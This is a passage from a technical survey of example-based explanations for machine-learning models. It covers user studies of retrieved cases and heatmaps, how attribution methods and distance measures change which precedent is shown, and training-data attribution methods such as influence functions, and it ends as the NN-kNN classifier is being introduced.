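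The kind of example also affects what people conclude. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (2019) tested two kinds on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, where people draw an object and a network tries to guess it. Normative examples were other people's drawings of the object the user had meant to draw. Comparative examples were drawings of different objects that resembled the user's attempt. When the network failed, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the network better and thought it more capable.

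Normative examples raised people's opinion of the network just after it had failed. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limitations. If they lower someone's opinion by revealing a real weakness, they have served their purpose. The cases a twin system shows after an error are closer to comparative examples than to normative ones, since they usually come from the wrongly predicted class.

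### Whether people catch the mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured how accurately people accept or reject a network's labels. They showed 320 people photographs with the network's predicted label and confidence. Half the participants judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the other half judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. The retrieved cases were the three training images of the predicted class whose activations in the last convolutional layer were closest to those of the photograph.

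The test photographs were split equally among those the network had classified correctly, those it had misclassified, and adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the network fail.

| Shown with the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
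| Confidence and a heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown retrieved images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM, by about half a standard deviation. Grad-CAM did no better than the heatmap of the most prominent object, which a separate program drew without using the classifier. People therefore made no measurable use of anything Grad-CAM revealed about the reasons for the network's classifications.

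Before each question, everyone, including the group with no explanation, had seen three random and clearly recognisable training images of the predicted class. The nearest images therefore helped beyond the benefit of seeing typical ones. Typical cases did better in the Kannada experiment, but for familiar objects, a case chosen to match the query can add useful information. For example, if the closest lorikeets in the training set all have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacks, the bird probably isn't a lorikeet.

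With dogs, retrieved images significantly reduced people's accuracy compared with the confidence score alone. The closest images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog for a Gordon setter, and most people couldn't see the difference. No group did well, considering that two-thirds of the labels were wrong and rejecting every one would have scored about 67%.

Retrieved images did much of their harm when the picture being classified was adversarial, meaning someone had tampered with it. They helped with natural dog photographs. When these were weighted to match how often easy and hard ones occur, people with retrieved images made the right decision 82.9% of the time. A simple rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence was right 81.1% of the time, and people with heatmaps or confidence alone did worse than the rule.

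Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw retrieved images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The difference is in the same direction as in the main study, but it is weak evidence because a t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.09.

These neighbours weren't matched by feature contributions, as COLE-HP's would have been. We don't know whether matching them that way would help people, because none of these experiments compared a group given attribution-matched cases with a group given ordinary neighbours. The evidence for the advantage of matching by attributions comes only from agreement scores and simulations.

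### When the retrieved case is another person

People like explanations by case much less when the decision is about a person. *Position* (Dodge, 2022), which argues against explaining by cases, draws on two earlier experiments. In 2018 Binns and colleagues compared four styles of written explanation for decisions such as loans and car insurance. The case-based style described one earlier customer with a similar record and what had happened to her. In 2019 Dodge and colleagues studied explanations for predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. Their case-based explanation gave the number of identical people in the training data and the share of them who had reoffended.

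In both experiments, people rated the case-based style as the least fair. In the first, this effect appeared mainly when participants could compare several styles. A sensitivity explanation, which states what change in a person's record would have changed the prediction, was rated fairer. Participants in the 2019 study complained that a defendant had been compared with too few people, or that barely half of those people had reoffended.

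Dodge calls the worst of these explanations self-refuting. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the outcome that the model predicted. Matching by feature contributions would not have prevented this, because people with identical features get identical contribution vectors and would still be at distance zero from each other.

Ford and colleagues object that the explanations in the 2019 study summarised cases as statistics, whereas most systems show individual cases. The objection is fair, but the 2018 study described an individual case and got a similar result.

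The low ratings don't show that the explanations were bad, because retrieved cases can give people a good reason to call a prediction unfair. For example, a model may predict that a defendant will reoffend when most people with the same record did not. An organisation that chose its explanations by how fair people found the decisions would have a motive to hide this information. Dodge's examples are evidence against using cases to reassure people, but much weaker evidence against using them to check a model.

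*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations by example with explanations by rule. Neither improved people's performance on the task, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong. Rules did give people a slightly better understanding of the system.

### Clinicians, heatmaps and similar patients

The largest body of evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Feature attributions, mostly heatmaps, appeared in 37 studies and example-based methods in 11. The studies were generally of poor quality. About two-thirds had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

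Clinicians tend to like heatmaps. In one survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and clarity. The better experiments on accuracy are less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of it became wrong. In an emergency department that used a model with Grad-CAM in routine work, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

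Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect of explanations on decisions, one of the more favourable totals in their review. Their examples include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those six points came from the prediction and only 0.8 from the explanation. This weakens the total, because any study that compares "AI with explanation" to "no AI" combines the two effects.

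Results were worst for safety. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two studies, did harm in two, had no effect in one, and had mixed results in one. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, including ones the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for example-based explanations, and suggest that comparing examples makes clinicians think more actively than looking at a highlighted region does. But their category is very broad, and includes prototype networks and counterfactuals, which are altered or generated images that would have received a different prediction. The strongest study in it compared generated counterfactuals with LIME and LRP heatmaps. The counterfactuals scored higher on trust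 and satisfaction, but the 118 participants weren't medical experts and weren't shown retrieved patient cases.

The study closest to explanation by retrieved cases showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of heatmaps, to make them slow down and deliberate. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The gain was significant and came mainly from specialists, who were presumably best able to judge whether the past cases were comparable.

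## How the attribution method and the distance decide which case is shown

Two designers can take the same model, training data and query, match cases by feature contributions, and still show the user different cases. Such a system depends on at least seven choices, most of which the user never sees.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Attribution method | SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP |
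| Baseline | All zeros, the average input, a sample of training inputs, a blurred copy of the image |
| Layer | Input features, a hidden layer, channel totals |
| Output class | Each case's own predicted class, the query's predicted class for every case, the difference between two classes |
| Sign | Signed scores, absolute values, squares |
| Scale | Raw scores, scores divided by each feature's typical spread, vectors scaled to equal length |
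| Comparison | Euclidean distance, cosine, sum of element-by-element products |

In their survey, Poché and colleagues found it unclear whether any approach to measuring similarity is better than the others.

### One refused applicant and five possible precedents

In this constructed example, a lender's model scores applicants' risk of default from 0 to 100. The average applicant scores 45, and the model classifies anyone who scores 50 or more as high-risk. Feature contributions are measured in points above or below the average.

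| | Missed payments | Debt | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4 | 2 | 0 | 51 |
| Case A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| Case B | 8 | 4 | 0 | 57 |
| Case C | 6 | 12 | 8 | 71 |
| Case D | 4 | −2 | 0 | 47 |
| Case E | −4 | −2 | −1 | 38 |

The next table compares the query with each case in six ways. A higher number means a closer match for cosine and the sum of products, and a lower number means a closer match for the rest.

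| Comparison | A | B | C | D | E | Case shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 4.47 | 12.96 | 4.00 | 9.00 | A |
| Cosine | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.60 | −0.98 | B |
| Sum of products | 18 | 40 | 48 | 12 | −20 | C |
| Euclidean, absolute values | 1.41 | 4.47 | 12.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 | D |
| Euclidean, divided by typical spread | 1.02 | 4.02 | 4.90 | 0.80 | 8.06 | D |
| Euclidean, each case's own predicted class | 1.41 | 4.47 | 12.96 | 8.00 | 1.00 | E |

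Plain Euclidean distance returns case A, which got the same score as the query for roughly the same reasons. Cosine distance compares only the proportions between contributions, so case B is a perfect match even though the evidence against that applicant was twice as strong. An applicant with contributions of (0.4, 0.2, 0) would also match perfectly, despite scoring 45.6 and being classified as low-risk.

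Unlike a small Euclidean distance, a high cosine doesn't mean that two scores are close. Cosine suits a user who wants to know which kinds of evidence mattered, but not an analyst who wants to know how often similar scores are wrong. Scaling every vector to length 1 before measuring Euclidean distance ranks cases in the same order as cosine, because for such vectors ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v).

The sum of products, or inner product, equals the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. Case C has the largest inner product because its contributions are large, although debt and income mattered more in that case than missed payments did. Roberts and colleagues use inner products to find pairs of images that are similar for the same reasons. This favours pairs with large concept scores unless the vectors have equal lengths.

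Converting the scores to shares that add up to 1, as the alike-parts method does with squared attributions, causes a different problem. A query with shares of (0.6, 0.4) has a similarity value of 0.52 with an identical case and 0.60 with a case whose shares are (1, 0). The less similar case ranks higher because its attributions are more concentrated.

With absolute values, the search returns case D, in which debt counted in the applicant's favour. It returns the same case when each contribution is divided by its feature's typical spread, assumed here to be 1 point for missed payments, 5 for debt and 2 for income. Dividing by 5 makes a difference in debt count for little. This scaling stops one highly variable feature from dominating the search, but here it also hides the difference that put the two applicants in different classes.

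Case E was low-risk for nearly the opposite reasons. The scores for "high-risk" and "low-risk" add up to 100, so its contributions of (−4, −2, −1) to "high-risk" are (4, 2, 1) to "low-risk". If the retriever calculates each case's vector for that case's own predicted class, it matches a good payment record that helped one applicant with missed payments that hurt another. A designer can avoid this by calculating every vector for the query's class.

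The baseline can also change which case is returned. An example uses the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ from the background section, a query at (1, 1), and stored cases at (2, 0.5) and (1, 1.2). With integrated gradients and a baseline of (0, 0), the query and the case at (2, 0.5) both get contributions of (0.5, 0.5), so the distance between them is zero and the search returns that case. With a baseline of (1, 0), the query gets (0, 1), the case at (2, 0.5) gets (0.25, 0.75), and the case at (1, 1.2) gets (0, 1.2). The distances from the query are now 0.35 and 0.20, so the search returns the case at (1, 1.2) instead.

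### Three tests of fourteen similarity measures

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) proposed three tests that a similarity measure should pass before being used to choose examples. They applied the tests to logistic regression and neural networks on two image, two text and two tabular datasets.

Nine of the 14 measures apply Euclidean distance, cosine or the inner product to the raw inputs, the last hidden layer or all hidden layers together. The other five use gradients of the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. An example's gradient measures how the loss on that example would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters.

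- **Model randomisation.** Rank the training examples by similarity to a query, first with the trained model and then with one whose parameters are random. If the two rankings are closely correlated, the measure largely ignores what the model has learned.
- **Same class.** Check whether the most similar training example belongs to the class that the model predicted for the query. This is the agreement score with one neighbour.
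- **Same subclass.** Randomly merge the original classes into two, train a model to tell these two apart, and check whether the most similar example comes from the query's original class. Only correctly classified queries count.

The table shows seven of the measures, with success rates averaged over the experiments.

| Measure | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
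| Euclidean, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Inner product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Inner product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Inner products did badly for the same reason that case C won in the loan example. A few training examples had extremely long vectors, and the gradient-based inner products chose them again and again, whatever the query's class. In symbols, a suitable example zᵢ is certain to lose to an unsuitable one zⱼ whenever

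‖φ(zᵢ)‖ < ‖φ(zⱼ)‖ · cos(φ(q), φ(zⱼ))

where φ turns an example into its vector. If zⱼ has a vector ten times as long, a cosine just above 0.1 is enough. Training examples that the model predicts badly tend to have long gradients, so this measure can keep showing users the oddest records in the case base.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. But its near-perfect score on the same-class test is partly built in. For logistic regression, they show that the measure equals

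cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

where x and x′ are the two inputs, and r and r′ are their residuals. A residual is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the example's label and 0 elsewhere. The label is the predicted class for the query and the recorded class for a training example.

Suppose the model gives a query probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). It predicts the first class, so the residual is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A training example with the same features but a recorded label of the second class has a residual of (0.8, −0.9, 0.1). The cosine between the residuals is −0.81, so this identical input gets a strongly negative similarity. A fraud analyst would want to see that record, because it is a false alarm with the same features as the new alert.

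The same-subclass test is harder to pass in this way, because the merged labels don't identify the original class. On this test, residuals alone scored about as well as guessing. The cosine of gradients still came first, but it beat the cosine of all hidden layers by only 0.015, with standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.20 across the experiments. Raw inputs also did slightly better than the last hidden layer, so a high score on this test may reflect how similar the inputs look rather than how similarly the model processes them.

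Hanawa and colleagues did not test contribution vectors. COLE would probably do very well on their same-class test, for the same reason its agreement scores are so high. Their other two tests would be more informative.

### Purer neighbours on TinyImageNet

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez) does test contribution vectors, in an experiment on photographs of 200 kinds of object. Its method tries to avoid counting the same evidence twice when two features carry overlapping information. For an image network, it treats each channel in the last layer as a feature and works as follows:

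1. Run the network on a calibration set and record each image's channel activations and class scores.
2. Predict the class score from all the other channels, and keep the part they can't account for.
3. Predict the channel's own activation from the other channels, and again keep what is left.
4. Fit the remainder of the score to the remainder of the channel. The slope, multiplied by the channel's activation in a new image, is its contribution.

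For an ordinary image network, this procedure should give almost the same contributions as multiplying each channel's activation by its weight, as in COLE-HP. The class score is an exact weighted sum of the channels, so a regression that holds the other channels fixed recovers each channel's weight. The remaining differences are centring and a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. The procedure matters more for tabular inputs, which pass through nonlinear layers before they reach the output.

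The retrieval experiment used a ResNet-18 network, with 100,000 training images as the case base and 10,000 validation images as queries. The researchers standardised each coordinate, scaled every vector to length 1, and retrieved the eight nearest images by Euclidean distance. The neighbourhood's purity, the proportion of neighbours with the right class, averaged 71.3%, compared with 65.4% when the search used raw activations. The experiment compared the method only with raw activations, so it can't show whether the method does better than COLE-HP or SHAP.

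The paper is unclear about whether purity measures agreement with the query's predicted class or its true class. The formula counts neighbours whose label matches the predicted class, but the paper attributes the lower mean to misclassified queries whose neighbours come from the wrong class. Those neighbours would raise purity under the formula, so the explanation makes sense only if the researchers compared labels with the true class.

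Either way, purity has the same weakness as COLE's agreement score, because the contributions are calculated for the predicted class. Random training images from that class would get a purity of 1 under the formula, or about 0.76 (the network's accuracy) if purity is based on the true class, and both are higher than 0.713.

*NObSP* also reports that the average distance to the neighbours fell from 0.855 to 0.408. This would also happen if all images with the same predicted class moved closer together, so it isn't independent evidence of better matches.

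The tighter neighbourhoods can make a mistake harder for a user to notice. In one example, the network classified a picket fence as a space heater with 90% confidence. The contribution search returned four space heaters, whose grids resemble the slats of a fence, which helps a developer see why the network made the mistake. The activation search returned two picket fences among its four images, which would help a user notice the error.

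The paper proposes low purity as a warning that doesn't need labels for new inputs. Without a label, the only class available for the fence is "space heater", and all four neighbours shown have that label, so there would be no warning. The paper's suggestion to show both kinds of neighbour seems more useful.

### Different methods, different scores

Any uncertainty in the attributions also carries over to the choice of case. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the features in the same order. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that a single method's scores also vary with its settings, especially the baseline.

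*GRANITE* (2026) traces the differences to two decisions: how a method represents a missing feature, and how it divides credit for effects that depend on several features together. The first matters even in a linear model if its features are correlated. Suppose a model uses only income, but postcode predicts income. One version of SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, so postcode gets no credit. Another infers them from the known features, so postcode gets some credit for predicting income. The distance between two applicants with the same income but different postcodes is therefore zero with the first version but not with the second.

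The scores also depend on the kind of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same prediction for the same input. In 76.8% of them, the models' sets of three features with the largest SHAP values differed, and in 8.0% the sets had no feature in common. Models can reach the same prediction in different ways, so this isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP. But a bank that replaces its model should recalculate the scores for the whole case base, and analysts may then see new precedents for decisions that haven't changed.

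### When a small change replaces the case

Attributions can also change when the input barely does, and sometimes they should. In the fraud example, an accurate attribution has to jump at $10,000 because the model's score does. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a common definition of stability as how similar the explanations are for similar inputs, by which this jump counts as instability. Another definition in the same paper works better here, under which small changes in unimportant features should have little effect on the explanation.

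Sarpong and Commey also cite studies in which an attacker could change an input to produce almost any attribution map they wanted while hardly affecting the prediction. Someone who controls the query, such as a fraudster, could in principle use this to influence which past case an analyst sees.

A designer can check how easily the nearest case would change by comparing its distance from the query with that of the second-nearest case. If the query's contribution vector moves by at most ε, its distance to each stored case changes by at most ε, so the nearest case stays the same as long as the second-nearest is more than 2ε further away. In the loan example, case A is nearest at 1.41 and case D is second at 4.00, so the vector would have to move by at least 1.29 before another case replaced case A.

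In a large case base, the gaps in distance between neighbours are usually much smaller, so their order changes easily. This does little harm if the new nearest case leads the user to the same conclusion, but one neighbour may be a false alarm and the next a real fraud. Showing several neighbours is a simple way to guard against this.

### A feature that can't change the approval

Some objections apply even to scores that are calculated exactly. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. All other features are irrelevant. They prove that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values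 for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can get a score of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute score is irrelevant.

A constructed example shows how this can happen. A lender approves all existing customers, and approves new ones only if they have a steady income and no missed payments. The query is a new customer who meets both conditions. Those two facts guarantee approval whether or not the customer is new, so being new is irrelevant. If 20% of applicants are new, 90% have a steady income, 50% have no missed payments, and these features are independent, the Shapley values are:

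| Feature of the query | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| New customer | No | −0.23 |
| Steady income | Yes | +0.05 |
| No missed payments | Yes | +0.29 |

Being new gets a larger score than steady income because Shapley values measure how the expected outcome changes as each feature becomes known. Before the lender knows anything else, learning that an applicant is new makes approval less likely. This change is legitimate to measure, but a user could easily mistake it for what the approval depended on.

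The confusion also affects retrieval. An existing customer with the same income and payment record is 0.37 away from the query, although those two facts guarantee both approvals. That distance can be defended, because the lender would have approved the existing customer anyway, so the proofs don't establish that matching by SHAP values is always wrong. But they do show that a close match need not share the facts that guaranteed the prediction, and that calculating the values more accurately won't fix this.

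### How many of the cases would change?

No study appears to have directly measured how many retrieved cases change when only the attribution method changes. Kenny and Keane compared three methods by agreement score, but two retrievers can have the same score and return entirely different cases. Weerts and colleagues compared distance measures on fraud data, but used SHAP for all of them.

The closest work is by Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, who compared neighbourhoods between attribution methods on eight datasets. They rank the features by attribution, find the query's five nearest cases according to one method, and check how close those cases are according to another. Each neighbour c gets the score

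a(c) = 1 − (D(q, c) − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)

where D is the distance according to the second method, and D_min and D_max are its distances to the nearest and farthest cases. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to closer neighbours.

The score can be high even when the two methods would show different cases. If the nearest case is at distance 1 and the farthest at 101, a neighbour at distance 6 gets 0.95, even if hundreds of other cases are closer. Pirie and colleagues used the scores to combine attributions from several methods, not to count shared neighbours.

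Research on training-data attribution gives some idea of how large the changes could be. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) compared the nearest neighbours of a test image with the training images that their method rated most influential. The two sets overlapped by 26% to 35% for a simple model of handwritten digits, and by 2.6% to 5.6% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of ranking training documents for language models. They tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients. For methods that used different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65%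 only when word overlap was paired with text embeddings. For four of the methods, they also inspected 60 pairs of neighbourhoods, where a neighbourhood is an example's five nearest documents. They chose the examples with the most and least overlap, so these pairs don't show what is typical.

Neither study used contribution vectors, so the figures don't transfer directly to systems like COLE. The missing experiment would take little compute because the model needs no retraining. Researchers could keep the model, case base and queries fixed, calculate the vectors with several attribution methods and baselines, and count how many of the five nearest cases stay the same. They should also record how often changing the method or baseline reverses the outcome shown to the user, for example from a real fraud to a false alarm.

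## Whether the retrieved cases had any part in the decision

A retrieved case can match the query in every feature contribution without having had any effect on the trained model. The search compares contributions calculated from the finished model, so it works equally well on cases the model never trained on. Weerts and colleagues' case base includes some of these cases.

Similar feature attributions don't show that the model made its decision because of the retrieved case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit. Its method ranks training data by similarity, and the paper makes no claim about influence. Users may still assume that the retrieved case influenced the decision. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies a cat as a carnivore,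 where the explanation is a training image of a tiger. One person may see the tiger as a similar case, while another may conclude that the model would have classified the cat differently without the tiger in its training data, which similarity alone can't establish.

### A duplicated payment

Suppose a fraud model classifies payments by amount alone. Training puts the threshold halfway between the largest legitimate payment and the smallest fraudulent one. The training set has legitimate payments of $2,000 and $8,000, and fraudulent ones of $12,000, $12,000 and $40,000. The query is a new payment of $12,000, and the retriever returns one of the two $12,000 payments in the training set.

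| Removed before retraining | Threshold | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | Fraud |
| The retrieved $12,000 payment | $10,000 | Fraud |
| The $40,000 payment | $10,000 | Fraud |
| Both $12,000 payments | $24,000 | Legitimate |

The retrieved payment is a perfect match, but removing it alone doesn't change the prediction. Payments of this kind still mattered, because removing both does change it. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified setting in which every kind of example has at least one spare. In that setting, removing any single example has no effect, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally among examples of the same kind.

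*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) considers a test example that is an exact copy of a training example. If the original lies far from the decision boundary, removing it from the training set may hardly change the prediction, even though one would expect it to be the most influential training example.

### Estimating the effect of removing a case

Training-data attribution tries to measure such effects. The most direct method, leave-one-out, retrains the model without one example z and records the change in the loss on the query q:

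I(z, q) = L(q; model trained without z) − L(q; original model)

To explain a prediction, one can calculate the loss for the predicted class. A positive result means the training example z supported the prediction. Testing every example this way requires one retraining per example. Neural networks require more, because two training runs on the same data can give different predictions and the results have to be averaged.

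Influence functions estimate the same effect without retraining. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to neural networks in 2017. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, gives the estimate as

I(z, q) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It describes how the example pushes on each of the model's parameters.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into a movement, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat.
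- ∇L(q) is the gradient of the loss on the query, which converts that movement into a change in the query's loss.
- n is the number of training examples, so 1/n is the weight of one example in the average.

For example, a clinic predicts that every patient will wait 50 minutes, the average of 100 past waits. The loss is half the squared error, so H is 1. One past patient waited 149 minutes, and the query patient waits 60. The gradients are 50 − 149 = −99 and 50 − 60 = −10, so the estimated influence is (−99 × −10)/100 = 9.9. Removing the long wait would lower the average to 49 and raise the loss from 50 to 60.5, a change of 10.5. The estimate is close because one wait in 100 has little weight.

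Influence is much harder to estimate for deep networks. The Hessian of a network with 100 million parameters has 10,000 trillion entries, so researchers approximate its product with the query's gradient. They have to repeat this for each query, which can take hours. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, but neither is generally true of deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones.

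*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) partly defends influence functions. In neural networks, their estimates closely match a different quantity, which is roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the other predictions close to those of the trained model. That is useful for studying a finished network, but it doesn't show what the network would have predicted if it had been trained without the case.

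Duplicates remain a problem. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the standard method estimates a group's effect by adding up its members' effects, which misses interactions between them. In the payment example, removing either payment alone has no effect, so the method estimates zero effect for the pair, although removing both reverses the prediction.

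More accurate estimates are now possible, but they take more computation. *MAGIC* (2025) calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through the whole training process. For a training run of T steps, this takes T + T log T steps, or roughly ten times the original training if T is 1,000. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that the result predicts the effects of changing the training data almost perfectly, but that each prediction needs its own pass back through training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) adds that a score describes only the training run for which it was calculated, and that its validity depends on the training settings. The restriction to one run is acceptable when explaining a deployed model, because the user is asking about the model which that run produced.

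### Removing the most similar sentences

If similar cases were usually the influential ones, a quick search could replace these calculations. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They used BERT, a language network, to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to decide whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). They compared three measures of similarity in the network's second-to-last layer with five methods based mainly on gradients.

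For each of 50 test inputs, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the network, and measured how much the probability of the originally predicted class fell. The table shows results for five of the eight methods.

| Examples chosen by | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Entailment, 50 removed | Entailment, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
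| Chance | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |

Among all eight methods, a similarity measure came first in two of the four columns and a gradient-based method in the other two. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reasonably call similarity "surprisingly competitive". They also estimated that influence functions over the top five layers would take about six days for all 1,821 test sentences in the sentiment data, compared with 0.2 seconds for similarity. The removal test used a faster version of the gradient-based methods, limited to the last layer, so it doesn't show how well the slower version would have done.

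The results support a claim about large groups of similar examples, not about the three or so that a user normally sees. Removing the 50 nearest sentences by Euclidean distance had no more effect on sentiment than removing 50 at random, but removing the nearest 500 cut the probability by more than half. This would be expected if the network learns the same thing from many sentences, as it does from the duplicated payments. Some of the effect may come from a change in class balance, since the nearest sentences tend to share the predicted class. Removing random examples of that class would have been a better control.

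Similarity and gradients also gave only modestly correlated rankings of which examples were important. Schoenegger and Roth found a negligible correlation in newer language models. They suggest that different methods can still do equally well in practice because the methods agree on which of two documents matters more. But in their pairwise test, described earlier, gradients and embeddings often disagreed about that too.

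Gradients aren't a reliable standard either. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that in language models, gradient similarity depends more on the answer's format than on the task's content. Two multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects could therefore appear to influence each other.

None of these comparisons used contribution vectors. To test a system like COLE, researchers could remove the cases with the closest contributions, retrain a small network several times, and compare the effect with that of removing random cases from the same class.

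### Tracing a prediction to part of a training image

Even if a training image did influence a prediction, the user still has to guess what the network learned from it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, try to find the parts of the training image that mattered. Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss for the query and for each training image.
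2. Score each training image by the cosine between its gradient and the query's. A high score means that a small training step on the image would also reduce the loss on the query. A strongly negative score means that the step would increase it.
3. For the highest- or lowest-scoring images, measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. Average the result over noisy copies of the image to get a heatmap.

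In symbols, the heatmap for a training image x with label y is

∂/∂x cos(∇L(q), ∇L(x, y))

This heatmap is drawn over the training image, rather than over the query as an ordinary heatmap is, and it depends on the query. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, it highlights the dog when the query shows a dog and the person when the query shows a person.

Bacha and George chose the cosine of gradients partly because it did well in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. They also tried influence functions, but these often returned odd-looking images, and they preferred the cosine because its images resembled the query. Resemblance is a poor reason to choose a measure of influence, because an odd-looking image may have affected the prediction.

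To test the heatmaps, they used 50 CIFAR-10 test images and the 20 highest-scoring images for each. They kept only some of the pixels in each high-scoring image, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one more step. A negative number in the table means the step reduced the loss on the test image.

| Pixels kept | Highest-ranked pixels | Random pixels |
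|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-ranked pixels did significantly better when the researchers kept 60% or less. But the high-scoring images came from a set held out of training, so they had played no part in the network's predictions. The test shows that the heatmap can find pixels that would be useful in a further training step, but not that the network had learned from those pixels.

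A second experiment gives better evidence of a link to training. Bacha and George added a red square to the training photographs of sheep and trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. A Grad-CAM heatmap of a misclassified sheep highlighted the animal, because the photograph had no square to highlight. The new method found a training photograph of a sheep and highlighted its red square.

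A twin system would probably not reveal this problem. It would mostly retrieve cases from the predicted class, and none of the training photographs of cows had a red square. Training feature attribution is more useful here because the mistake depended on something missing from the query.

### Letting the retrieved cases vote

The other answer to the objection is to build a classifier whose output comes from the retrieved cases. ProtoPNet does this with image patches. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, do it with whole cases. Their classifier, NN-kNN, works as follows:

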